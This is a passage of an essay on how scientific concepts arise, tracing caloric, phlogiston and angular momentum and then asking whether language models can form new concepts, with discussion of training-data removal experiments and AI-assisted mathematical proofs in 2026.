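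Carey, following Kuhn, explains why Priestley did not simply have the concept of oxygen under another name. Priestley used "dephlogisticated air" sometimes for oxygen and sometimes for air with extra oxygen in it. A translator could choose the right modern phrase each time, but would then lose Priestley's reason for using a single term, which was that he thought all these samples had something in common. "Phlogiston" also depends on "principle" and "element", which had different meanings in the old theory, so a reader has to learn all three together.

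Caloric was a fluid that was supposed to make things hot. Lavoisier and his colleagues introduced the word in 1787 to avoid using "heat" for both the sensation and its cause. In his textbook, Lavoisier said that caloric need not be a real substance and could stand for whatever pushes the particles of matter apart. This was nearly as cautious as Faraday's request, but he also listed caloric as a simple substance, and most people thought it was real.

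*Age of Invention Counting Caloric* points out that some of the main pioneers of modern thermodynamics believed heat was a kind of matter, called caloric. They got some correct results from this theory. Isaac Newton's formula for the speed of sound gives about 280 metres a second in air at 0 °C, when the real value is about 331. In 1816 Pierre-Simon Laplace argued that a sound wave releases hidden caloric as it compresses the air, which warms the air and makes it springier. This multiplies Newton's figure by about 1.18, which gives about 331. In 1824 Sadi Carnot compared caloric in a steam engine to water falling through a mill, and concluded that the most work an engine can get from a given amount of heat depends only on the temperatures it works between. Both conclusions are still accepted, but Carnot was wrong to assume that all the heat entering the engine also leaves it, because some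 of it turns into work.

A wrong concept can evidently be useful when the results depend on only part of it. Laplace's result required only that air get hotter when compressed, which it does. But if heat is a fluid, as the caloric theory held, rubbed metal should eventually run out of it. This made it hard to explain how rubbing could produce heat indefinitely, as Count Rumford found it did when he bored cannon with a blunt drill in the 1790s.

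### Angular momentum

Asking whether the word or the concept came first assumes that the concept arose at a particular time. That time can be hard to identify, as it is for angular momentum, which is roughly the amount of turning motion something has.

Textbooks define the angular momentum of an object of mass $m$ as

$$\vec{L} = \vec{r} \times m\vec{v},$$

where $\vec{r}$ is an arrow from a chosen point to the object and $\vec{v}$ is its velocity. The sign $\times$ is the cross product, a way of multiplying two arrows to get a third at right angles to both. Angular momentum stays constant unless something twists the object from outside.

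Long before anyone wrote this, Johannes Kepler had found that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. Newton proved in 1687 that this must happen whenever the force on a planet points towards the Sun. If $A$ is the area, then

$$|\vec{L}| = 2m\frac{dA}{dt},$$

so Newton had proved that a planet's angular momentum is constant. When the Earth is closest to the Sun, it is 147.1 million kilometres away and moving at 30.29 kilometres a second. At its farthest it is 152.1 million kilometres away and moving at 29.29. Multiplying distance by speed gives almost exactly the same number in both cases.

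Newton also discussed spinning tops, which keep turning until the air slows them, and compared them to planets. *A Historical Discussion of Angular Momentum and its Euler Equation* (Sparavigna, 2015) describes several later steps. In 1746 Daniel Bernoulli and Leonhard Euler each proved that angular momentum is conserved for a small mass sliding in a smooth tube. In 1803 Louis Poinsot represented rotations by lines at right angles to them. William Rankine gave the modern definition of angular momentum in 1858 and credited the name to R. B. Hayward. Before that, English writers usually said "momentum of rotation".

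Even the best mathematicians did not immediately understand what they had found. Caparrini (2021), in *When did torques and angular velocities become vectors?*, reports that Euler derived a formula for the turning effect of a force in 1764, but noticed that turning effects combine in the same way as arrows only when he derived it again in 1780. The 1780 paper was not published until 1793, when the French Revolution had cut off most scientific contact with Paris. In 1798 Laplace found that every isolated system has a fixed plane, which we would now describe as at right angles to the arrow representing its total angular momentum. According to Caparrini, scientists at the time did not know that this arrow existed, and Laplace found the plane using areas and a lot of algebra. Siméon Denis Poisson then represented turning effects by triangles, partly because he wanted to undermine Poinsot.

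People acquired the concept of angular momentum gradually. Newton could use it to predict how fast a planet moves, but he had no general way to add the turning of several bodies about different axes. Poinsot could do that, but he had neither the name nor a separate theory of the cross product, which physicists began to use systematically only towards the end of the nineteenth century. Any date for when people got the concept depends on which of these uses one cares about. Other concepts with a long history, such as zero, probably developed gradually too. People also had parts of the later concepts of heat and force well before they had good words for them.

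### Did the questions change?

The strongest version of Kuhn's view does not fit these cases very well. If the subject had changed completely between Boerhaave and Black, Fahrenheit's mercury experiment could hardly have been useful to both, yet Black accepted the readings even though he rejected the explanation. The Victorian Web describes an even clearer example of continuity. Poisson based his theory of how heat spreads on caloric, and Joseph Fourier assumed nothing about what heat is, but their theories were mathematically equivalent.

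Kuhn later defended a narrower thesis, *local incommensurability*. A small group of terms that people learn together, such as "phlogiston", "principle" and "element", may have no translation into the later language, while most other words keep their meaning. A common objection is that historians could not then explain old theories to us. Carey replies that historians learn such terms as a child or an anthropologist would, and then teach them to us without translating them. This seems right, and it means that people may be able to learn a concept even if nobody can express it in existing words.

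Norsen gives temperature as a counterexample to Kuhn and Feyerabend. Physicists first identified temperature with thermometers, then redefined it by the motion of molecules, and later by entropy, a measure of how many microscopic arrangements a system can have. Each new definition explained the earlier one, and the last also covered cases that the molecular one did not. Norsen concludes that physicists kept the same concept and learned more about it.

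That account is convincing about what happened after people had separated temperature from heat, but it explains less about how they separated them, which is the part Carey studied. No theory after Black uses the Experimenters' "degree of heat", so it cannot be the same concept as any later one. Norsen and Carey could both be right, because they are mostly describing different stages of one history.

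New concepts mostly changed the detailed questions, not the rough ones. People asked why things burn both before and after Lavoisier, and everyone could see whether an answer explained the candle in the jar, so people with different concepts still had something to argue about. But people stopped asking how much phlogiston charcoal contains, and nobody before Black could have asked how much heat is hidden in a pound of steam. A new concept could change the questions without a new word. In nearly all these cases, some scientist had at least part of the concept before the word existed. The words mattered more for other people, who could learn them without repeating the experiments, and for stating what to look for next.

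### Words that failed

Historians mostly write about words that succeeded and a few famous failures, such as phlogiston, so these cases don't show that a new scientific word usually leads to progress.

A better sample would be a list that somebody wrote before knowing how things would turn out, such as Lavoisier's 1789 list of simple substances. Of its 33 entries, 23 are still elements, including 17 metals. Another 5 are earths such as lime and magnesia, which turned out to be compounds, as Lavoisier had suspected. The remaining 5 are light, caloric and the three acid radicals. The list's overall record is very good, but most of the 23 were familiar materials such as gold and iron, so they are weak evidence about newly invented concepts. The record is much more mixed for the entries that nobody had isolated.

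Faraday's letters also record some of the words he and his friends considered and dropped, including "eastode", "oriode" and "zetode". These words would not obviously have failed. Faraday also could not tell which of the words he kept would matter most. When he thanked Whewell for "anode", "cathode", "anion", "cation" and "ion", he wrote that he would have "but little occasion for" the word "ion".

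## Can an AI form a concept missing from the text it learned from?

Researchers choose the text a language model learns from, so they can leave out every text that uses a concept, train the model on the rest, and see whether it forms the concept anyway. This is similar to rerunning the history of physics to see whether people would arrive at angular momentum a second time, which nobody can do.

### Taking out angular momentum

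The AI alignment researcher Tsvi Benson-Tilsen suggested a test of this kind in an online discussion. Developers would remove everything about angular momentum from a model's training text but keep the texts about momentum and about rotation. They would then give the model some examples and time to think, and ask it questions about angular momentum. He said correct answers would surprise and impress him. He would be less impressed by a model that picked up the category "red and smaller than a microwave", which only joins two familiar ideas.

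Novelty alone would not impress Benson-Tilsen. A short program could take a list of mathematical properties and, for every pair P and Q, define the spaces in which anything with property P also has property Q. With 200 properties it would print 39,800 definitions, and he guesses that some would be new and useful.

In an exchange collected in *All of Nick_Tarleton's Comments + Replies*, Nick Tarleton expected a near-future reasoning model to pass the angular momentum test. Given several suitable problems, it would identify $\vec{r} \times \vec{p}$ (where $\vec{p}$ is momentum) as a recurring quantity. With further sets of problems, it could learn to sum this quantity over several objects, and so on. Benson-Tilsen replied that this would not surprise him very much, and that his own example was "very underspecified/confused" because he had not decided what the developers should delete. Physicists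 had worked on angular momentum in detail before they had an explicit cross product, so perhaps the cross product should be deleted too.

Either choice causes problems. If the cross product stays in the training text, the model has half of the modern definition of angular momentum and might find the rest by trying short formulas. Removing it would also remove a good deal of electromagnetism, because physicists use it for the force on a charge moving through a magnetic field. Deleting every later idea that depends on angular momentum would remove much of quantum physics as well. A model could then fail because it had learned so little physics.

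Benson-Tilsen concluded that new concepts are large and that their histories are "smeared out", so the result of the test would be a matter of degree. For example, a model might get as far with angular momentum as Newton did, but not as far as Poinsot.

Another participant in the discussion doubted that new concepts are crucial. They argued that creativity is mostly combining existing concepts, and that very clever people can handle more at once, have better building blocks and search more efficiently. If so, current AI systems would already have most of the tools and mainly need to get better at noticing their mistakes and sticking to long plans. Benson-Tilsen disagreed. He thinks differences between adults are a poor guide to what intelligence requires, because nearly every child does the hard part, building an understanding of the world.

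The cognitive scientist Margaret Boden made a distinction that seems to favour Benson-Tilsen. *Creativity identified with transformation*, a University of Sussex lecture slide, quotes her as calling an idea merely novel if the rules that produce familiar ideas could also produce it, and genuinely original if they could not. By this standard, all 39,800 definitions are merely novel. But if Rule and Piantadosi are right that every concept is a combination of very basic parts, no idea is original in Boden's sense, including angular momentum. The two sides would then disagree mainly about how many combinations a system must try before it finds a good one, which experiments can measure.

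### Arithmetic without zero

Zeng and colleagues ran a much smaller version of the removal test. They trained models on 10,000 sums such as $4-6-1-4=-7$, each with two to four single digits on the left. They held back every sum in which zero appeared on the left or was the whole answer. The symbol 0 still appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and 20.

This put the models in roughly the position of Babylonian scribes. The Babylonians wrote numbers in base 60 and used a symbol to tell 3601 from 61, but did not think of zero as a number. The Indian mathematician Brahmagupta defined zero as a number in 628 CE. By Zeng and colleagues' count, this was more than 2,400 years after zero's Babylonian origins. Some writers have suggested that the Indian idea of nirvana made zero easier to accept.

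The researchers then gave the four models the sums they had held back, such as $3-3$ and $2+6+0$. One model was tiny, and the other three were the size of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Two of the larger ones had first learned English from web text. None of the four could do the sums with zero. They kept improving on ordinary sums, but their accuracy on the sums with zero did not rise.

When Zeng and colleagues mixed 64 sums with zero into the 10,000, a model that had already learned English got more than 60% of the test right, and with 1,024 it got more than 90%. On average, this model needed 48.5% fewer examples than one that had not learned English.

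The researchers had removed mathematical symbols from this model's English text and turned numerals into words, so the text could still contain "zero" and "nothing". The idea was missing from the sums but probably not from the English. The model may have connected an unfamiliar use of a symbol with a word already in its training text, much as children in Carey's account learn number words before they know what the words mean. Zeng and colleagues leave open whether this happened.

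They also repeated the experiment with each of the other digits. The models did best when the missing digit was in the middle of the range, and worst when it was 0 or 9. In base eight, which has no 8 or 9, the hardest digits were 0 and 7. Inside the model, a missing 4 or 5 resembled more of the other digits than a missing 0 or 9 did. One possible explanation is that the models can fill a gap between digits they have learned but cannot extend the series. If so, they fail with zero partly because it is at the end of the series. They also struggle with nine, which a child who understands the numbers up to eight can reach without a conceptual leap.

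The researchers found the same failure in two models with about a billion parameters (the internal settings that training adjusts). They gave these models new symbols for all the digits because the usual ones had appeared many times in the training text. One of the models, Llama 3.2, had learned from up to 9 trillion pieces of text, which must have mentioned zero constantly. It is therefore very unlikely to have failed because its text lacked the concept. It did not connect the concept with the new symbol, so failing this test is weak evidence that a model lacks the concept.

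All these models are tiny by 2026 standards, and they had to answer without reasoning step by step. A system that could reason that way might compare $4-3=1$ with $2-3=-1$ and infer that $3-3$ must lie in between. Zeng and colleagues suggest testing this but have not done so.

### Models that have read only old text

Developers can train a model only on text from before a certain date, which removes all later discoveries at once instead of a single concept. Historians already know what those discoveries were. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

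In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) describe the largest model of its kind they know of. Talkie has 13 billion parameters and learned from 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words) of English text from before 1931. They propose testing whether it can come up with later inventions, such as the helicopter that Igor Sikorsky patented in 1935 or the computing machines that Alan Turing described in 1936. So far they have reported only simpler tests. In one, they measured how well Talkie predicted the text of nearly 5,000 short descriptions of historical events. Its predictions were worse for events after 1930, especially those of the 1950s and 1960s.

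In another test, they showed Talkie and similar models some short programs in Python, a modern programming language, and asked them to write new ones. Each model had 100 attempts at each problem. The correct answers were all single lines or small changes to the examples. For instance, Talkie was given a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet, and it wrote the decoder by changing a plus to a minus. Levine and colleagues suggest, plausibly, that Talkie understood the idea of an inverse, but people had that idea long before 1930. Applying it in a new notation is useful, but it is not what Hassabis asked for.

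Some later text also got into the training data. Levine and colleagues filtered the documents with a program that looks for anachronistic phrases, but Talkie still knew some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany, and named Franklin Roosevelt as president in 1936. Such a leak would matter much more in a test of discovery, where one sentence could give away the answer. The old text is also full of scanning errors. In the researchers' experiments, models learned only 30% as efficiently from raw scans as from text that people had transcribed. A model could therefore also fail because of scanning errors.

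The chat version of Talkie had modern help too. Levine and colleagues used one of Anthropic's Claude models to grade its replies and another to hold practice conversations with it. Willison points this out in *Introducing talkie* (2026), and also describes asking Talkie for an SVG (a computer drawing format) of a pelican riding a bicycle. It replied that someone had generated one in 1860. One silly answer doesn't prove much, but discovery requires noticing when something does not fit, and Talkie's reply gave no sign that the term was new to it.

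Michael Hla's GPT-1900 is about a quarter of Talkie's size. For *GPT-1900 Contradiction RL v6*, Hla rewarded the model for reasoning well about experiments that the physics of the time could not explain, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model's physics score was 0.58, and a later version did better. The score is hard to interpret without a description of what earns a full mark.

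This training also did some of the discoverer's work, because Hla chose the observations that turned out to matter. Physicists in 1900 had to pick them out from many other oddities. A grader who knows modern physics can also steer a model towards it without stating it. The standard starting model also "includes some post-1900 data", according to *GPT-1900 D34 Physics CLM (Pre-1900 Only)*, so Hla trained a separate version without it. The version that scored 0.58 probably started from the standard one.

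In *Domain Adaptation and Reasoning Frameworks in Language Models*, De Bernardis (2026) trained a small model on 2,851 books, filtered to remove astronomy and any mention of Copernicus or the Earth's orbit. De Bernardis trained a second version further on Ptolemy, Aristotle and other astronomers from before Copernicus. Each version completed 1,680 sentences, such as one about why planets sometimes seem to move backwards. Another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, judged the results.

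| What the judge found | Without the astronomers | With the astronomers |
|---|---|---|
| Any mention of the Earth moving | 8.3% | 5.7% |
| A clear statement that the Earth moves | 4.2% | 3.3% |
| Some development of the idea that the Earth moves or the Sun is central | 5.1% | 4.0% |
| A clearly Earth-centred view | 3.3% | 1.9% |
| Astronomy with no clear view | 41% | 54% |

One completion included the words "the whole earth moves on its axis". But about 94% of the completions were only partly coherent, and this one went on to confuse the Earth's motion with the stars'. The version trained without astronomers' writings produced text about a moving Earth more often, so the idea probably did not come from reasoning about the planets. Some of the 2,851 books were fairly recent, and the filters may have missed a few modern phrases.

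Ancient astronomers also knew the idea of a moving Earth. Aristotle reports that the Pythagoreans believed in it, and Ptolemy argues against it at length. De Bernardis chose this case partly because Copernicus rearranged existing concepts, such as planets and orbits, without needing a new kind of thing. So even a coherent argument that the Earth goes round the Sun would have shown that a model can find a new theory, but not necessarily that it can form a new concept.

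De Bernardis also trained a larger modern model on the same astronomers' writings. Its explanations became much more old-fashioned, but among answers in any one style, old or modern, the balance between Earth-centred and Sun-centred views changed little. Training a modern model on old texts is therefore a poor substitute for training a model without modern texts.

### The argument that language models cannot leap

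Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks language models would fail Hassabis's test however well people ran it. His paper *LLMs can't jump* (2026) uses three terms from the philosopher Charles Peirce. Deduction works out what follows from a rule, and induction finds a rule that fits many cases. Abduction proposes a new rule or cause to explain something surprising. Zahavy thinks language models have mastered induction and are rapidly mastering deduction, but are "structurally incapable" of the leap abduction requires.

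The main example is general relativity. In 1907 Einstein realised that someone falling from a roof would not feel their own weight. He also imagined a physicist in a lift accelerating through empty space. Objects the physicist dropped would all seem to fall at the same rate, as they do on Earth. Einstein concluded that gravity and acceleration are locally indistinguishable, which physicists call the equivalence principle.

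Zahavy argues that neither induction nor deduction could have produced this principle. Newton's theory fitted the data almost perfectly. Its one known failure concerned Mercury, whose orbit turns by 43 seconds of arc per century more than the theory predicts. Mercury goes round the Sun about 415 times in a century, so the error is

$$\frac{43}{415 \times 1{,}296{,}000} \approx 8 \times 10^{-8},$$

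or about one part in 12 million. A system that learns by reducing its errors would have had almost nothing to reduce. Deduction could not help, because it needs the principle as a starting point. Zahavy concludes that Einstein relied on remembered physical sensations, and that an AI would need something similar, such as a simulated world in which it can act.

The argument about data is weaker than it looks. Zahavy accepts that Einstein was also dissatisfied because Newton's gravity acts instantly across any distance, which the newer theories of electricity and light do not allow. He also thinks an AI could find such a contradiction in the scientific literature. An AI can therefore have a reason to look for a new theory even when the old one predicts very well. Zahavy is right that finding a contradiction does not resolve it, but people face that difficulty too.

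Farmer (2026), in *Abduction Without a Body?*, disputes the claim that a reasoner needs a body. Farmer accepts that bodies helped people create scientific representations in the first place, but not that every later reasoner needs one. Balani and Panda (2026), in *LLMs Don't Pay for the Jump*, describe Farmer's main exception, in which someone recognises that two separately developed structures are the same. The equivalence principle may be a case of this. In Newton's theory, an object's resistance to being pushed depends on its inertial mass $m_i$, and the pull of gravity on it depends on its gravitational mass $m_g$, so

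$$m_i a = m_g g.$$

Experiments had shown that the two masses are equal to within about one part in a billion. Anyone could read this result and ask why two different quantities always match, but physicists had known of the match for two centuries without reaching Einstein's conclusion.

Balani and Panda also cite a reply by Zheng-Xin, who points out that Richard Feynman later reached Einstein's equations from quantum theory, largely by deduction and without the lift thought experiment. But Feynman started from physics that nobody had in 1915 and knew which equations he was aiming for. A language model also seems to have less need for a body if it can write and run simulations. Tenenbaum and colleagues' program already did something similar by turning a description of blocks on a table into a physical simulation.

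Balani and Panda agree with Zahavy that language models cannot make the leap, but give a different reason. Their example is Max Planck, who proposed in 1900 that matter exchanges energy with radiation only in units of $E = h\nu$, where $\nu$ is the frequency and $h$ is a constant. The older theory implied that a hot object gives off infinite energy. They think Planck abandoned it because the cost of keeping it had become too high, and that a system can produce a genuinely new axiom only if its costs rise with its errors:

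$$\frac{\partial E_{\text{cost}}}{\partial \varepsilon} > 0,$$

where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the error. A language model uses the same amount of energy to produce a wrong word as a right one.

Balani and Panda's history is doubtful. Planck had new measurements of heat radiation in October 1900 and quickly found a formula to fit them. He introduced the units of energy some weeks later to explain the formula, and most historians do not think the infinite energy was what worried him. Their other example, Ludwig Boltzmann, counts against their argument. Boltzmann suffered for defending the existence of atoms, but he was right about them, so his suffering did not come from an error.

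Balani and Panda also offer a theorem. They argue that a model's uncertainty about the next word is independent of whether the text calls for reasoning beyond the training data, because that uncertainty depends only on the model's settings and the text in front of it. This does not follow, because whether the text calls for such reasoning also depends on the text, so the two could be closely related. Their better evidence is an experiment in which a large Llama model fell from 100% accuracy on familiar problems to 17% on very unfamiliar ones, while its uncertainty barely changed. This suggests that the model did not detect the limits of its knowledge, at least by that measure. But a system that runs its program and tries again when it fails uses more computation on wrong answers than on right ones. Ordinary coding agents work like this, so they already have a rough version of what Balani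 and Panda say is missing.

Nobody has yet run a test that would settle whether language models can make such leaps. Special relativity might be a fairer place to start than general relativity. Before Einstein, physicists already had the formula

$$t' = \frac{t - vx/c^2}{\sqrt{1 - v^2/c^2}},$$

where $v$ is the speed of a moving object and $c$ is the speed of light. As Zahavy notes, Henri Poincaré regarded $t'$ as a "fictitious time", and Einstein's radical step was to treat it simply as time. Hla has also trained *GPT-1905* on text from before 1905, including some about Hendrik Lorentz's theory of electrons, from which the formula comes. Someone could ask this model about two identical clocks, one of which goes on a long journey at 60% of the speed of light and comes back. For every 75 minutes that pass on the clock that stayed at home, the other shows 60. Anyone who thinks of $t'$ as only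 an aid to calculation has no particular reason to expect this, so the question would separate having the concept from having the formula.

### Systems that add to their own concepts

Cao and Yang wrote in July 2026 that no current system could form the concept of number just by looking at groups of objects. They rank AI systems on four levels. Ordinary chatbots are on the lowest level because they work with the concepts people give them. Systems such as AlphaEvolve, which repeatedly propose solutions and improve them using a fixed test, are on the second. DreamCoder is on the third because the functions it saves add to its vocabulary, but people still choose its tasks and its test of success. A system on the fourth level would decide for itself which concepts it needed and whether they were worth keeping. Cao and Yang think no system has reached this level.

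Newer work comes closer, at least in simple settings. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (October 2026) describes four procedures for revising a physical theory. One looks for cases where a quantity that should be conserved does not balance, and proposes something unseen to make up the difference. When the researchers hid a charge of 1.200 units per event, the procedure estimated it at 1.192. Wolfgang Pauli reasoned similarly in 1930, when he proposed the particle now called the neutrino because some energy seemed to be missing from radioactive decay.

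Another procedure looks for a few variables that can replace a complicated description. On 24 artificial systems with known answers, its own proposals passed the researchers' tests 17 times. But on 129 systems that other scientists had published, it found no useful simplification that passed.

These procedures can add a quantity that was not in the original description, so they do more than supply a missing word. But the researchers had already supplied the general idea that an imbalance may mean something is missing, and the procedures only had to work out how much was missing. They are therefore at about DreamCoder's level and do not refute Cao and Yang.

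Their claim is still hard to assess, because they say that models inherit their concepts from the training data, and people also inherit most of theirs from other people. Asking how much help a system needs is more informative. The small models in Zeng and colleagues' study needed dozens of examples of zero. In the exchange with Tarleton, Benson-Tilsen says he would be very surprised if a model trained on a thousandth as much human text soon matched current models on language. He has also come to think that AI systems may form some partial new concepts, particularly where they get quick feedback, though he doesn't expect many to be as useful as the ones people make. Mathematics offers very quick feedback, so the AI proofs of 2026 are an obvious place to look for such concepts.

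## Have the AI proofs of 2026 given mathematicians new concepts?

Mathematics is a good test of whether AI can supply new concepts because a computer can check a proof step by step. Once a proof has been checked, nobody needs to argue about whether it is correct, only about what was new in it. The most famous AI proof of 2026 is an especially clear case because people had been able to state the problem for 167 years.

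### A question from 1859

The Riemann hypothesis is about how regularly prime numbers occur. There are 78,498 primes below a million. A standard formula, the logarithmic integral $\mathrm{li}(x)$, gives about 78,628, which is 130 too many. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture about where a certain function, the zeta function, equals zero. It is equivalent to saying that the formula for primes is never far off:

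$$|N(x)-\mathrm{li}(x)| < \frac{\sqrt{x}\,\ln x}{8\pi} \quad \text{for every } x \ge 2657,$$

where $N(x)$ is the number of primes up to $x$. For a million, this allows an error of about 550.

Mathematicians in 1859 already had the concepts they needed to understand the Riemann hypothesis, or could pick them up from Riemann's nine-page paper. Proving it therefore shows an ability to solve problems, which is separate from the ability to formulate them. The proof could still have needed new concepts, just as physicists needed the concept of the atomic nucleus to explain why the Sun shines. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) quotes the mathematician Terence Tao, who said in March that people prize such problems partly because they expect that "a new type of mathematics has to be created", or that someone has to find a new connection between distant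 areas. Only the first of these would clearly involve a new concept.

Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, proved the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026 with the company's AI model Claude.

### Seventeen million lines

On 20 November, Alpöge released the proof in Lean, a programming language for proofs that a computer can check, instead of publishing an ordinary paper. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that it has 175,187 files and about 17 million lines. Rubinstein checked it in four ways and found no errors. One check used a second, independently written program, which accepted all 1,484,729 definitions and other statements that the main theorems depend on.

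Five days later Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, also working with Claude, posted a version with about 76,000 lines. They also posted a more readable edition, which is longer, at about 300,000 lines.

*Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) called the original proof almost unreadable on 28 November. That was fair, and Alpöge himself said of the proof's contents, "I bet most is unnecessary in the end". But people had already started to learn from it.

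The main idea has a recognisable ancestor. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes Alpöge's announcement, which describes the proof as a descendant of an argument by Sergei Stepanov. Stepanov's argument dates from the 1960s and deals with an easier version of the hypothesis, in which polynomials play the part of whole numbers. To show that some set of points is small, he built a polynomial that equals zero at every one of them several times over, as $(x-3)^2$ does at 3. A polynomial of degree $D$ has at most $D$ zeros, counting repeats. If it has a zero repeated $m$ times at each of $N$ points, then

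$$mN \le D, \quad \text{so} \quad N \le \frac{D}{m}.$$

With a degree of 1,000 and zeros repeated 20 times, there can be at most 50 points.

People find repeated zeros by differentiating, but nobody knows how to differentiate a whole number. The new proof imitates the repeats with a long chain of theta lifts, an existing technique for turning functions with one kind of symmetry into functions with another. Alpöge had combined two ideas, one of them new, in a simpler setting, and guided Claude to a similar situation in the actual problem. Claude then suggested how long the chain should be. For a sum over primes up to $X$, the chain has about $\sqrt{X}$ links, or 1,000 when $X$ is a million.

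From this description, the proof looks more like what Tao calls a new connection than what he calls a new type of mathematics. But the description is short, and the details may contain more.

Fuller accounts are appearing quickly. Rubinstein has posted a 265-page guide that he wrote with three AI systems. It derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality and reduces that inequality to 13 hypotheses in classical terms. The guide does not prove any of the 13 outright, so readers still have to rely on Lean for them. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) lists a 45-page outline of the shorter proof, a 73-page account that states which steps it takes on trust, and an interactive map linked to the code. On 1 December, Jack Thorne lectured on the proof to hundreds of mathematicians in Cambridge (Plus Maths, *Jack Thorne on the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*).

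McBurnett also reports that within ten days the company Axiom had extended the method to a more general hypothesis about whole families of number systems, assuming three published theorems. A concept has to be reusable in new cases, and the method evidently is. But AI did much of the work in all these projects, so they are better evidence that the method can be reused than that people have learned to reuse it.

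### A formula that looked like a miracle

People have got further with an earlier result, partly because it fits on a few lines. It concerns the Jacobian conjecture, which is about polynomial maps, rules that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The conjecture says that if such a map never sends two very close points to the same place, then it never sends any two points to the same place, however far apart, and another polynomial map can undo it.

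In July 2026 Alpöge announced a counterexample with three variables. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, note that the announcement credits Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Claude Fable with work that led to the map. If we write $u$ for $1+xy$, the map sends $(x,y,z)$ to the three numbers

$$\begin{aligned}
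&u^3z + y^2u(1+3u),\\
&y + 3xu^2z + 3xy^2(1+3u),\\
&2x - 3x^2y - x^3z.
\end{aligned}$$

Anyone can check by hand that the map sends three different points to $(-\tfrac14, 0, 0)$. Checking that it keeps nearby points apart takes a bit longer. This requires showing that a polynomial called the Jacobian determinant is constant. The determinant could have had degree 18, with 1,329 coefficients besides the constant term. All of these have to be zero, but three polynomials of degree seven have only 360 coefficients in total to adjust.

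Tao discusses this apparent miracle in his blog post *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026). Others had already found a geometric explanation, and Tao rewrote it to need as few miracles as possible. (His post gives 1,299 coefficients instead of 1,329, which seems to be a slip.)

The explanation starts with multiplication. Multiply a linear polynomial such as $s-\tfrac12t$ by a quadratic one and you get a cubic. Most cubics are products of three different linear factors, so there are three ways to choose which factor was the linear one. For example,

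$$s^2t-\tfrac14t^3 = t\,(s-\tfrac12t)(s+\tfrac12t).$$

Tao's formulas match these three choices with the three points in the counterexample:

| Point | Linear factor |
|---|---|
| $(0,\,0,\,-\tfrac14)$ | $t$ |
| $(1,\,-\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $s-\tfrac12t$ |
| $(-1,\,\tfrac32,\,\tfrac{13}{2})$ | $s+\tfrac12t$, with its sign reversed |

The map sends three points to one place because a cubic has three linear factors. It keeps nearby points apart because, as long as the linear and quadratic polynomials share no root, a small change to the cubic moves its roots only slightly, and you can still tell which root belongs to the linear polynomial.

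A linear and a quadratic polynomial have five coefficients between them, but the counterexample needs three variables. Tao removes one variable by fixing the resultant, a number that is zero exactly when the two polynomials share a root, and another by fixing one coefficient of the cubic. The remaining pairs must form a space equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space. Tao proves by calculation that they do, but says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for it.

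Here an AI supplied a construction, and people made sense of it using factoring and resultants. Mathematicians have used both concepts for well over a century but lacked the idea of using them here. We can't tell from the formula whether Fable found it by thinking about cubics or in some quite different way.

In *The Crisis of AI-Generated Mathematics*, Max Weinreich (2026), who opposes any use of AI in mathematics, objects that Tao's explanation was itself a report of AI-generated thoughts. He compares this to a novice who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Tao disclosed only that he used a chatbot to discuss the problem and confirm several calculations. That makes it hard to say how much of the explanation is his own, but it doesn't mean he only relayed the chatbot's thoughts. Mathematicians did take up the counterexample. By Weinreich's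 count, tens of follow-up papers appeared within a week, many written with a lot of help from AI.

Other results have been harder to absorb. In the list of posts on his blog, What's new, Tao calls his August post on another counterexample only "a partial digestion". The same month, Alpöge announced that the six-dimensional sphere has a complex structure, roughly meaning that complex numbers can serve as coordinates on it in a consistent way. The paper, written with Claude, is nearly 100 pages long, and Quanta Magazine quotes the geometer Mohammed Abouzaid calling it "so poorly written".

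Claude had also produced a new result about the zeta function before the full proof. Scientific American's *No, Anthropic's AI didn't just solve math's hardest problem* called it AI's first major advance on the distribution of primes. Two Anthropic mathematicians then examined the work to understand it and see how it related to earlier results. Anthropic says the result extends the reach of mathematicians' ideas and was an unintended by-product of a request that Claude failed to fulfil. So Claude can at least find something worth proving that nobody had asked for, which is a small step towards formulating problems.

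### From the first proof to the right one

A theorem can take a long time to become part of how mathematicians think. In *Mathematics in the Age of AI*, Tao (2026) divides the process into five stages. Someone generates a proof, someone verifies it, and someone explains it clearly. Other mathematicians then digest it, meaning they accept it and start using it in their own work. Finally the result enters the textbooks, which Tao calls *canonicalization*. By then mathematicians have stated it in its natural generality, connected it to related results and given it "its right proof rather than its first proof".

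AI is already strong at the first stage. Tao cites a test of ten research problems whose solutions had never appeared online. Expert referees accepted at least one AI solution for seven of them. Verification is also getting faster. Tao thinks AI has a mixed record on explanation, because AI-written proofs often cover trivial steps at length and interesting ones too briefly.

A proof can also be too polished. Human authors tend to leave signs of the steps they found difficult, such as an unusually careful lemma or an apologetic remark, and readers can see from these where to slow down. Tao struggled through Jean Bourgain's difficult papers as a young man and came to understand how Bourgain thought.

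New concepts are most likely to emerge in the last two stages. After Newton's proof about the planets, mathematicians took more than a century to develop a general concept of angular momentum. Anyone judging that proof after two weeks would also have found no new concept.

Canonicalization also helps explain why AI does so well. Tao points out that AI systems learned their mathematics from theories that people had spent centuries building and rebuilding. Claude did not have to invent theta lifts, for example. The proof is still as much of an achievement, because human mathematicians also inherit their tools. But success in a well-organised field is weak evidence that AI will succeed in fields where people have not yet found good concepts.

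### Does a proof have to be intelligible?

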